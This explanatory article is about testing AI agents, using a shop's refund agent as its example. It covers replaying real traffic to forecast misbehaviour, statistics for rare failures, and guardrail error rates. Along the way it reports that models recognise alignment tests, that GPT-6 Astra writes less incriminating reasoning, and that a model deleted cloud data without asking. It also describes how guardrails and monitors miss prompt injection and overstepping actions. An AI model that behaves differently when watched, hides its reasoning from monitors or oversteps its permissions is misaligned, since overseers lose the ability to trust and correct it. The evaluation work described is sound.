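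A recognisable test does not by itself distort the model's behaviour, so the team also examined the model's chain of thought. The model reasoned about how someone would grade or monitor it in 0.12% of real conversations, compared with 0.84% to 76% of runs in conventional tests, depending on the group of tests. It stated that it was in an alignment test, meaning a test for behaviour such as deception or cheating, in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in such tests. On all of these measures, the rates in replayed traffic were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic.

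In this experiment, GPT-5.2 replied to openings from its own traffic. A new model has to continue a conversation in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, and it might notice that the style isn't its own. More recent models may also be better at recognizing tests. In September 2026, the news site Transformer reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's latest flagship model, can detect when people are evaluating and monitoring it.

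For the refund workflow, using recorded requests removes the most obvious signs of a test, such as a customer called Test User with order number 12345. The environment can still contain others. For example, an agent that calls a payment tool named "sandbox_refund" has good reason to suspect that no money will move.

### Rebuilding the tools around a recorded run

Most ChatGPT replies need few tools, but a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one run. Many of those calls depend on files and services that have changed since the original run. OpenAI can't let an unreleased model work on the live systems, because it could cause real damage during the test.

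Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model imitate the tools. They used about 120,000 runs from OpenAI employees' work with Codex, the company's coding agent, and gave the imitating model four aids:

- The original run. An identical call can receive the identical result, and a similar call a plausible variation. This also reproduces failures such as a lost connection, which often provoke bad behaviour.
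- The code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container. Commands that need nothing from outside run there for real.
- A searchable database of past tool calls and their results, which shows what a given tool's answers normally look like.
- Read-only access to network services, so that the imitation can check what a query would have returned.

To test the result, they showed GPT-5.4 the same opening with two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid helped on its own, and the benefits appeared to add up.

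The second aid probably matters most for the shop, because it has ordinary software update the stored records wherever possible. Liu and colleagues found that language models do this task badly. The shop's equivalent is its dated copy of the order database. The first aid becomes less useful the further the new version departs from the recorded run.

The 49.5% also needs some caution. The team spent eight rounds improving the simulator against this kind of judge while also strengthening the judge, so the simulator may do better with this judge than with others. A simulated ending can also look real but contain the wrong facts. More direct evidence comes from replaying GPT-5.4 on its own coding traffic, which produced misbehaviour rates that OpenAI describes as "just about" within the error bars of the real rates.

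### Forecasts from public conversations

People outside OpenAI can't use its private logs, so the team repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The team had three newer models each write the final reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The forecasts were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

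In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the comparison to five models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but not to set an error budget. For the six behaviours most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools, the forecast errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. Two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting, so the sample contains little of what an agent does.

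Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for the model's conduct grew only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. A refund agent's worst mistakes show up in its actions, so the missing chain of thought should reduce the accuracy of the shop's forecasts less than it would for a researcher looking for deception.

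They also compared 15 models from four laboratories on the same public openings, with an OpenAI model as the judge. When choosing between suppliers, the shop could run a similar comparison on its own recorded requests, which would be more relevant than any public ranking. Its privacy terms would have to allow it to send the data to each supplier.

### What later system cards report

A laboratory publishes a system card with a new model to describe how the model was tested. OpenAI still includes forecasts in its system cards, but the forecasts have been hard to check.

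OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) forecast that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies would break the harassment policy, before OpenAI's other safeguards took effect. It warned that the estimates sometimes had significant biases. OpenAI acknowledged in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that by July it had changed the simulation too much to fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with the outcomes.

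The July card forecast a harassment rate of 0.0086% for GPT-5.6 Sol, less than a sixth of the earlier figure. But it also predicted no significant change in harassment from GPT-5.5, so most of the drop must come from a change in how OpenAI measures the rate. A firm that wants to check its forecasts has to keep the old graders and replay software running until it has the actual results.

In the July card, OpenAI improves the method by also replaying the old model and comparing the two simulations, which removes any error that affects both equally. When it replayed GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own traffic, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for the model's conduct. These figures include only the error from simulating the environment, so a real forecast will usually be further off because traffic also changes.

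One forecast did hold up in real use. In simulated coding work inside OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol more often took severe unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, and OpenAI's monitoring showed increases of similar size when employees began using the model. In the test of realism, though, GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one only 42% of the time, compared with 47.5% in April, when GPT-5.4 was the judge. The rate may be lower simply because a stronger judge is better at noticing flaws in the simulation.

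OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) forecasts that Astra will receive about 53% fewer flags for severe misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The graders read the chain of thought, and OpenAI says Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write incriminating things there, so some of the drop could come from misbehaviour becoming harder to see. This is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because Astra also behaved better in OpenAI's other tests, several of which looked at what the models did.

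### What a firm with its own logs can copy

The shop can copy most of the procedure. It can draw past requests at random and cut each one just before the decision, when the record already includes the order and any photo. The new version then takes the next step, and staff can label the results or check the labels a grader assigns. The shop should write down the expected error rate for each type of request before launch, keep the graders unchanged, and review a random sample of live decisions a month later.

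A team can also forecast a new version's live error rate by comparing its replay results with those of the current version. Suppose the live error rate is 3%, and in replay the current version gets 4% of decisions wrong and the new version 3.2%. The new version makes 0.8 times as many errors in replay, so its forecast live error rate is 0.8 × 3% = 2.4%. That would mean 240 wrong decisions a month instead of 300, saving $4,800. The calculation assumes that replay exaggerates both versions' errors by the same factor. This assumption will fail if the new version depends on something the replay reproduces poorly, such as a lookup that the current version never made.

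The shop can't match OpenAI's volume of traffic. At 35 per 100,000, the actual rate of calculator hacking, a fault would affect three or four of the shop's 10,000 monthly requests. At the forecast rate of 1.7 per 100,000, it would affect one every six months. Replaying a full month of requests would usually be enough to tell the two rates apart, but a week's requests, about 2,300, would contain no fault nearly half the time even at the higher rate. The method suits the shop's ordinary errors much better because they are far more common, at 3%.

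The shop also has no history of forecasts and outcomes. OpenAI learned about its 21-fold error only because it had recorded a forecast and checked it later. After one or two releases, the shop still will not know whether its forecasts tend to be off by a factor of 1.2 or of 21. Until it does, it should start each new version on a small share of requests.

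## How much a clean test result proves

Suppose the shop tests a new version of its refund workflow on 1,000 requests and finds no severe failures, such as a refund sent to a stranger's account. Severe failures are much rarer than the 300 ordinary wrong decisions a month. A clean result could mean that they never happen, or that they happen occasionally but, by chance, none occurred in the test.

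### The rule of three

Let *p* be the chance of a severe failure on one request. If the shop picks *n* requests at random and they fail independently of each other, the chance of a clean test is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The failure rate that leaves exactly a 5% chance of a clean test is therefore

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

By the rule of three, if *n* tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had seen no complications in more than 30 operations.

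After 1,000 clean cases, the upper bound on the rate of severe failures is 0.3%, so the shop can't rule out 30 severe failures among its 10,000 monthly requests. A single failure in those 1,000 cases would raise the bound to about 47 a month. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean cases, which is three months of traffic and would cost $120,000 for staff to check.

The bound is a cautious upper limit, so using it as an estimate can overstate the risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several bounds makes the overstatement worse. Suppose 1,000 cases contain no double payment and another 1,000 contain no payment to a stranger. The two bounds add up to 60 failures a month, but at that combined rate both tests would come out clean only 0.25% of the time. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends starting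 from what is already known about the risk and updating that with the test result. The estimate depends heavily on the starting point. For the same 1,000 clean cases, two standard ways of assuming no prior knowledge give estimates of about ten failures a month and about five.

### Repeated and missing cases

A test set often contains fewer independent cases than it appears to. Suppose the shop writes 50 refund situations and has a model reword each one 20 times, for 1,000 cases. If the agent treats all the wordings of a situation alike, only 50 of them are independent, and the bound is 6%, or 600 severe failures a month.

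Running the same case several times has a similar effect. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds, hotel bookings and insurance claims. To calculate the uncertainty, they resampled whole tasks, keeping each task's 20 runs together. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, this gave a standard error of 1.9 percentage points, compared with 0.5 points if all 10,140 runs had been independent. The 10,140 runs gave only as much information about the average success rate as about 600 independent runs would have.

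Missing cases are a bigger problem, because extra runs can't make up for them. If the test set leaves out other sellers' goods, which make up 5% of live requests, and the agent gets all of those wrong, the overall failure rate could be as high as 5.3% even after 1,000 test cases without a failure.

The same problem arises when the test cases are easier than real ones. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), the average success rate of ten models fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 52.1% on very long ones. If the shop tests mostly simple refunds that take three messages, it should not apply the result to disputes that take twenty.

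### Succeeding every time

τ-bench introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, pass^k is *p*ᵏ. At 97% per attempt, the chance that eight attempts all succeed is 0.97⁸, or about 78%. So if the shop's customers can resubmit a claim, an agent that correctly refuses a false claim in 97% of runs has about a 22% chance of paying it at least once in eight attempts.

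An average of 97% can conceal very different agents, however. If every task succeeds 97% of the time, pass^8 is 78%. If 97% of tasks always succeed and the rest never do, it is 97%. To measure it, a tester has to repeat each task. When *c* of *n* runs succeed, *WRIT* (2026) takes the share of all possible sets of *k* runs that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With four successes in five runs, pass^3 is 4/10, or 40%. The tester then averages this over all tasks.

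Li and colleagues' results show how much models differ in consistency:

| Model | Success rate per run | Tasks passed at least once in 20 runs | Tasks passed in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 87% | 16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71% | 46% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 94% | 13% |

The last column uses the counts of tasks that never failed. Li and colleagues report higher pass^20 figures for most models because they calculate (*c*/*n*)ᵏ, which gives some credit to a task with 19 successes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, their figure is 22% instead of 16%.

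GPT-6 Astra succeeds less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the number of tasks it passes on every run is nearly three times as high. On three-quarters of the tasks, it either always succeeds or always fails. This kind of agent would be easier for the shop to manage, because the shop can usually tell from a single run which cases the agent can handle and send the others to staff.

Coding tests show a similar pattern. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Astra earned full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 did so on nine, but Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on more tasks (47 against 36). Opus 5.5 would suit a programmer who can try several times and keep the best attempt, whereas a refund agent gets only one. The highest pass^3 in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) was 78.8%, for Claude Opus 5, though on only 17 tasks.

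### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

All these calculations assume that the grader is right. Suppose 50 of 10,000 runs (0.5%) are bad, and the grader catches 80% of the bad runs but wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. It flags 40 bad runs and about 100 good ones, so the measured failure rate is 1.4% instead of 0.5%, and 71% of the flags are false.

If the shop knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake, it can work back to the true rate. Let *f* be the true failure rate, *t* the share of bad runs the grader catches and *u* the share of good runs it wrongly flags. The share it flags in total, *g*, is

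*g* = *t* *f* + *u* (1 − *f*)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves an equivalent equation for the true rate. In the form that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives, the result is

*f* = (*g* − *u*) / (*t* − *u*)

In the example, (0.01395 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01) = 0.005, which is the true 0.5%. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

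The shop can find *t* and *u* only by having people label some runs and comparing their labels with the grader's. When failures are rare, the estimated failure rate depends almost entirely on *u*. If the grader catches 70% of bad runs but the shop assumes 80%, the estimate barely changes. If the shop takes *u* to be 1.3% when it is 1%, the estimate drops from 0.5% to 0.12%. If people label 500 runs as good and the grader wrongly flags five of them, *u* could still be anywhere between about 0.3% and 2.3%, and the true failure rate anywhere between zero and about 1.3%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a way to divide the labelling effort between good and bad cases that minimizes the final margin of error. For the shop, most of that effort should go to good runs.

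*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to GPT-5.4, which judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs labelled by people, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers then corrected its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. The margins of error allow for the small labelled set, but the researchers had to assume that the model's error rates were the same on the other pairs.

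That assumption is risky when the shop compares versions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that reusing one set of error rates for several models is valid only if the grader makes the same mistakes on each. A new version that writes more persuasive explanations could get more bad refunds past the grader. The correction also becomes unstable when *t* is close to *u*, because it divides by a number close to zero.

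Li and colleagues found many false flags even with an elaborate grader. Two models checked 19,390 messages from simulated customers for things the customer had made up, and debated those they disagreed on. Two people then checked a sample. They confirmed all 60 messages the models had passed, but one confirmed only 32 of the 60 flagged messages and the other only 30.

A grader that checks only for surface signs of success makes the opposite mistake and passes runs that failed. In 67% of about 80,000 failed runs, the agent had changed the records, ended the conversation properly and received no error from its last tool call. The change was usually wrong or incomplete.

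When failures are rare, the shop can avoid much of this trouble by having staff read every flagged run. In the example, reading the 140 flagged runs takes 14 hours and costs $560. Staff would confirm 40 failures, and dividing 40 by the 80% catch rate gives all 50 failures, including those the check missed. The shop no longer needs to know the false-flag rate, but it still needs known bad runs to measure the catch rate.

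### Comparing two versions

Suppose the current version gets 3% of decisions wrong and the new one gets 4% wrong, which would cost the shop another $8,000 a month. If each version handles its own random sample, the number of cases each one needs is about

*n* ≈ 8.6 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The constant 8.6 gives a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting a real difference. To distinguish a rate of 3% from one of 4%, *n* must be about 5,800 per sample, and reviewing both samples would cost more than $46,000.

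A paired test gives both versions the same cases. Cases that both get right or both get wrong then have no effect on the difference. If *d* is the share of cases in which exactly one version is right, the number needed is roughly

*n* ≈ 8.6 × *d* / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If the versions differ in this way on 2% of cases, about 1,700 cases are enough. Staff need to review only the cases where the two decisions differ, perhaps 34 of the 1,700, at a cost of $136. Random variation between the agent's runs increases *d* and reduces the saving. The test measures only the difference between the versions, so the shop still needs a random sample to learn the error rate.

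### Stopping early

If a team checks results as they come in and stops as soon as they look conclusive, an ordinary statistical test will give more false alarms than its stated rate. Five evenly spaced checks raise a 5% false-alarm rate to about 14%.

A sequential test is designed for checking results repeatedly as they come in. In Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, the tester chooses two failure rates to distinguish and keeps a running score. To distinguish 3% from 5%, the shop would add ln(0.95/0.97) = −0.021 for each correct decision and ln(0.05/0.03) = 0.511 for each wrong one. The shop accepts the version if the score falls to −2.25 and rejects it if the score rises to 2.89. These limits keep the chance of rejecting a 3% version to about 5% and the chance of accepting a 5% version to about 10%. The test takes roughly 410 cases on average, compared with about 780 for a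 test of fixed size. If the version makes no mistakes, the shop accepts it after 109 cases.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses this method in a tool that checks whether a new version of an agent is worse than the previous one. The tool can return "pass", "fail" or "inconclusive". If an agent succeeds in 45 of 50 runs and the required success rate is 85%, the result is inconclusive, because the agent's true rate could plausibly be below 85%. If it succeeds in 180 of 200 runs, also 90%, it passes. The tool also applies a stricter standard when it tests many scenarios at once. Otherwise, testing 13 scenarios, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would raise at least one false alarm about half the time.

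In Bhardwaj's experiments with three kinds of task, the sequential test needed 22 runs where the fixed test used 100, or 78% fewer. However, no agent failed a run, and without failures the sequential test's settings alone determine when it stops. Any agent that passed every run would have produced the same reduction. Bhardwaj also didn't make any version worse on purpose, so the experiments don't show whether the shorter test detects a decline. Experiments with deliberate faults are in preparation.

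AgentAssay also compares "fingerprints", sets of 14 numbers that describe a run, such as its length, its cost and the tools used. Bhardwaj reports that fingerprints detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time when pass rates detected none. The test included no deliberate change, so some or all of those detections could be false alarms. Bhardwaj also claims 100% savings from analysing stored runs, but acknowledges that these can't show how a new version behaves. The method assumes that runs are independent and that the agent stays the same throughout, which wouldn't hold if a provider cached answers or updated its model during the test.

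### Testing until it passes

If the shop's agent has a severe failure rate of 0.3%, a test on 1,000 cases has a 5% chance of finding no severe failures. The team might keep changing the prompt and retesting until a version passes. If none of the changes helps and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 versions passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The rule of three would then give a bound of 0.3% for a version that the team picked because it passed by luck.

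In practice the team also reads the failures and writes instructions to fix them. These instructions may improve the agent in general, or only help it handle a kettle with a cracked lid. To find out, the shop has to set aside some cases that nobody looks at during development and use them once, on the final version. If that version fails, the team can add the failures to its ordinary tests, but it needs new cases for the next final test.

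If the final test uses cases from the same pool as development, a clean result applies only to that kind of case, even if the design was frozen first. *FIRE* (2026), which uses recorded failures to make agents more reliable, froze its changes before a final comparison but took the tasks from the population used in development. It therefore claims an effect only on that kind of task. For the shop, the best final test is probably a sample of requests that arrived after the team finished its work.

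### Testing the risky cases more heavily

A random sample contains few of the requests most likely to go wrong. Suppose 1,000 of the shop's 10,000 monthly requests are risky, for example because the photo doesn't match the order record. If the agent gets 21% of these and 1% of the other 9,000 wrong, it makes 300 errors a month. A random sample of 1,000 requests would include only about 100 risky ones.

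In stratified sampling, the shop divides the requests into groups and decides how many to take from each. If it takes 500 from each group, it should find about 105 errors among the risky requests and five among the rest. The raw error rate of 11% is far too high, because the sample contains too many risky requests. To correct for this, the shop weights each group by its share of real traffic:

0.1 × 21% + 0.9 × 1% = 3%

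The standard error is 0.44 percentage points, compared with 0.54 for a random sample of the same size. The gain is larger within the risky group, where the standard error falls from about 4 points to 1.8.

The gain can be even larger for severe failures. If they can occur only in the risky group, 1,000 clean cases from that group lower the bound from 30 a month to three. But the shop has to be right about where severe failures can occur. One among the 9,000 ordinary requests would be harder to find than before, because the test now includes fewer ordinary requests.

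### Failures too rare to test for

Reducing the bound to one in a million would take three million clean cases, or 25 years of the shop's traffic. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini argued that testing alone can't establish failure rates this low. For example, it would take over 100,000 years of testing to demonstrate the requirement of one failure in a billion hours for critical aircraft systems. They also noted that, without other evidence, software that has run for some time without failing has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing.

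They also considered other evidence, such as experience with similar products, a careful development process or mathematical proof, and concluded that it could strengthen confidence but not justify such extreme figures. Relying on prior knowledge has the same problem, because to claim one failure in a million after 1,000 clean cases, the shop would have to be almost sure of it before the test began.

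One reply is that few systems need such a low rate. A wrong refund costs the shop $80 on average, so it can accept a bound of one in 10,000 for most failures. Littlewood himself, with John Rushby, gave another reply in 2012 for systems in which a complex component works alongside one simple enough that it may have no faults. If both must fail for harm to occur, the chance of harm is at most the complex component's failure rate multiplied by the chance that the simple one has any fault.

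For the shop, the simple component could be a few lines of code that block any refund larger than the price paid. If 1,000 clean cases show that the agent attempts such a refund at most 0.3% of the time, and there is a 1% chance that the code has a fault, the combined bound is three in 100,000, or about one excessive refund every three months. Reaching the same bound by testing the agent alone would take 100,000 clean cases. The shop has to justify the 1% by examining the code. The calculation covers only failures that the code is meant to stop.

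## Guardrails: learned checks on inputs, outputs and actions

Guardrails can attempt judgements that coded rules can't, such as whether a customer cracked the kettle lid himself, though their verdicts can be wrong.

### Four places in a refund run

The shop can place guardrails at four points:

| Point in the run | What the guardrail checks | Possible responses |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming message | Whether the request is one the workflow handles, and whether it tries to manipulate the agent | Pass it on, ask the customer to clarify, decline, hand over to staff |
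| Retrieved text | Whether a courier's note, product page or attachment contains instructions aimed at the agent | Pass it on, add a warning, remove the passage |
| Proposed tool call | Whether the refund fits the claim, the order and the policy | Allow it, block it and let the agent retry, ask staff |
| Reply | Whether it makes a false promise or reveals another customer's details | Send it, rewrite it, replace it with a standard message, hand over to staff |

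*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Uber uses to check incoming messages to its customer-facing agents. The operator lists the kinds of request an agent should handle, and a language model decides whether each message fits the list. In a test on invented agents for banking, travel and office work, a model given only a general description of the agent caught 57.3% of the requests outside the agent's job. With a list that the researchers had revised once after studying the errors, it caught 93.5%. It wrongly blocked about 3.6% of legitimate messages, no more than with the general description.

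A list of forbidden requests worked much worse, catching only 14.5% of requests outside the agent's job, presumably because nobody can list everything a banking agent shouldn't do. Using both lists roughly doubled the rate of false blocks, to 8.2%. The test probably overstates how well the list of permitted requests works, since the researchers used the same list to decide which answers were right.

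Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check that scans files, web pages and other tool results before the company's coding agent sees them. If a passage looks like an attempt to redirect the agent, the check adds a warning but still passes the text on. A false alarm therefore does little harm, because the agent can still use the flagged text, such as a courier's note.

The check on the proposed tool call matters most to the shop, because it is the last chance to stop a payment. *ToolSafe* (2026) gives such a check the user's request, the earlier calls and their results, the proposed call and, if available, a description of the tool. Auto mode gives its check much less. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, so that they can't lead the check to approve a bad action, and the tool results, because they might contain hostile text.

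The shop can copy only part of this design, because a customer can't authorise her own refund the way a programmer can authorise changes to his own code. The programmer's messages are therefore good evidence of what the agent may do, but the shop's check also needs the order record and the photo.

When auto mode blocks a call, it instructs the agent to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops the agent and prompts a person. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a similar loop, in which the agent receives feedback but not the check's internal reasoning. Retrying helps if the agent's only mistake was not asking for a photo, but it also gives a bad refund more chances to pass. If the check catches a bad refund 80% of the time, independently on each attempt, the chance that at least one of three attempts passes is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The shop should allow one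 retry at most, and only if the agent has obtained new information.

A check on the reply comes too late to stop a refund that the agent has already paid. Pal and colleagues' guardrails have this gap because they inspect messages and replies but not the steps in between. In IT Brew's *Agentic AI*, Arnav Garg of the security company Rubrik argues that even the best guardrails would not have prevented several recent incidents, because the failures were in tools, settings and network connections. Rubrik has a commercial interest in this argument, but it holds for any check that reads only the conversation. A reply check can still catch a message that promises $60 when no payment has gone out.

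### How a guardrail reaches a verdict

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit and Meta's Llama Guard classifier, both released in 2023, helped establish guardrails as separate components around a language model. Organisations now choose mainly between small classifiers, general language models that apply a written policy, and checks that compare an answer with its sources.

A small classifier learns from labelled examples to sort text into fixed categories. It can run quickly on little compute, but someone has to retrain it when the policy changes. Pal and colleagues found that a classifier trained on particular agents did well on those agents and worse on new ones.

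The categories also have to match the shop's problem. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether guardrails allow an action when the user has permission and block it when the user does not. For example, an employee might be allowed to issue a refund until a manager withdraws that authority. Qwen3Guard, which looks for harmful content, allowed 72 of 80 forbidden actions. It could also miss a polite request for an undeserved $60, because the request contains no harmful content.

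A second language model can instead read the shop's refund policy and judge whether a proposed refund complies. Staff can then change the policy without retraining anything. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is built for this, and Uber uses a general model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, in the same way. The results depend heavily on the model, as Jing and colleagues' figures below show.

A check against sources splits the agent's reply into separate claims, finds the relevant passage for each in the policy or order record, and uses a model to assess whether the passage supports the claim. If the agent tells a customer she has 60 days to return the kettle and the policy allows 30, the check should flag the reply. But it would pass a reply that correctly quotes the shop's own policy when the goods came from another seller, because it doesn't test whether the source applies.

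### When errors are rare, most flags are false

Suppose a guardrail checks every refund decision before it takes effect. It catches 80% of the 300 wrong decisions and wrongly flags 2% of the 9,700 right ones. That makes 434 flags, of which 240 (55%) are justified and 194 are false. Reviewing the flags costs $1,736 and prevents $19,200 in losses if staff correct every error they see. The 60 errors that the guardrail misses still cost $4,800.

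Now suppose the agent improves and makes only 30 errors a month. The same guardrail catches 24 of them and wrongly flags about 199 right decisions, so only 11% of its flags are justified. In general, with the same symbols as for the grader (*f* for the error rate, *t* for the catch rate and *u* for the false-alarm rate),

share of flags that are justified = *t* *f* / [*t* *f* + *u* (1 − *f*)]

Catching all 30 errors would raise the justified share only from 11% to 13%, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 19%.

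A review costs $4 and a prevented error saves $80, so the guardrail pays for itself as long as at least one flag in 20 is justified. At these rates, that holds until errors fall to about 13 a month. The shop might want to stop using the guardrail earlier, because staff who see mostly false alarms may start to approve cases without reading them.

Extra guardrails also add false alarms. If the shop uses all four checks and each independently flags 2% of good requests by mistake, together they flag 7.8% of good requests, or about 750 a month.

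*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting the share of flags that are justified over a range of plausible error rates, since organisations rarely know their true error rate. It also suggests checking only high-value decision points, where problems are more common. In the earlier example, 1,000 risky requests contained 210 of the shop's 300 errors. A guardrail that checked only those requests, with the same catch and false-alarm rates, would raise about 184 flags, 91% of them justified. It would catch 168 errors a month instead of 240.

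### Measured error rates

Both Anthropic, which developed auto mode, and outsiders have tested it. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and misses on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. A fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of the harmless calls and missed 6.6% of the actions that overstepped. A slower second stage, which re-examines only the flagged calls, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

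With 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage, and the cases include only bad actions that somebody noticed. Either problem could make the measured miss rate too low.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the risk was not. On the 160 actions the check examined, it missed 70.3% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 31.9% of the good ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's figures to the harder workload and don't think the two sets of results contradict each other. Of the actions that changed something, 36.8% never reached the check, because auto mode lets the agent edit files inside a project unchecked. When those actions are included, auto mode let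 through 81% of the bad ones.

Jing and colleagues ran a larger test on 1,215 requests, using public examples of access rules and two programs that apply the rules exactly. Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one of 448 forbidden requests and wrongly denied ten of 767 valid ones. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B wrongly approved 261 forbidden requests. gpt-oss-safeguard wrongly approved 12 but denied 174 valid ones. It made no mistakes on a separate set of 160 cases written in ordinary language.

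The last column below applies each pair of rates to the shop's 10,000 requests, of which the agent decides 3% wrongly:

| Guardrail and test | Missed | False alarms | Justified flags at the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, Anthropic's real cases | 17% | 0.4% | 87% |
| Auto mode, Ji and colleagues' ambiguous tasks | 70.3% | 31.9% | 3% |
| Uber's revised list, Pal and colleagues | 4.7% | 3.6% | 45% |
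| Qwen3.5-27B, Jing and colleagues' access rules | 0.2% | 1.3% | 70% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, same access rules | 2.7% | 22.7% | 12% |

None of these tests involved judging whether a customer's story is true, so the column is not a forecast for the shop. It does show that a good catch rate is not enough by itself to judge a guardrail. gpt-oss-safeguard caught 97% of forbidden requests, but at its false-alarm rate the shop's staff would have to review about 2,500 requests a month.

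False-alarm rates can be far lower when a guardrail has a narrow target. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that checks against help with dangerous weapons refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of live use, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation. *Exstill* (2026), a chip vendor's report, found that the vendor's guardrail flagged 9.8% of harmless items in public test sets, while three competing guardrails flagged 17.8% to 29.2%. Much of the gap between the two reports is probably due to the test items, since test designers often include harmless text that looks harmful.

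A developer can also choose a high false-alarm rate. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model with a check that sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. After Anthropic retrained the check, these diversions fell by about 85%, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The announcement gives no miss rate from before or after the change, so outsiders can't tell whether the change reduced protection, or by how much.

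### Testing a guardrail before launch

The shop needs recorded cases in which staff have decided whether the agent was right. It should report misses and false alarms separately, since a miss costs $80 and a false alarm $4. A combined score doesn't show which kind of error a guardrail makes. *BabelSafe* (2026), a test of guardrails in many languages, highlights a guardrail's low false-alarm rate only if it catches at least half of the unsafe cases, because a guardrail that flags nothing never raises a false alarm.

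A random sample of 500 requests would contain about 15 wrong decisions. If the guardrail caught 12 of them, its true catch rate could be from about 52% to 96%. If the shop instead drew all 500 from the risky requests, it would get about 105 wrong decisions for the same $2,000, enough to narrow the range to roughly 71% to 87%. This catch rate would apply only to risky requests, and the shop would still need a sample of ordinary requests to measure false alarms.

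Invented cases can supplement recorded ones, but error rates measured on them don't carry over to live traffic. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) makes this point about its own guardrail, which caught 69% of violations in a small set of hand-written examples.

Wrong labels can also distort the result. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports a miss rate of 9.5% on a public benchmark, which fell to 3.1% after the guardrail's developers cleaned up the labels. They had an interest in the lower figure, so the shop should have someone other than the guardrail's developer settle disputed labels.

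**Cases without a verdict.** A guardrail can block an action because it failed to produce a readable answer. Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B to give its findings and evidence along with each decision. In each of three runs on 160 cases, it produced no usable decision in 117 to 124 cases, and the software blocked all of those. An earlier run compared this version with one repaired by forcing the output format. The two looked equally safe because neither let through any forbidden actions, but the faulty version completed only 10 of 80 valid actions, compared with 71 for the repaired one.

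Repairs can also break cases that used to work. When Jing and colleagues switched from a simple yes-or-no prompt to the repaired version, 13 more valid actions went through, but two that had gone through before no longer did, including a refund under delegated authority. They recommend choosing in advance a set of valid requests that every new version must allow. The shop's set should include the $60 kettle with a clear photo.

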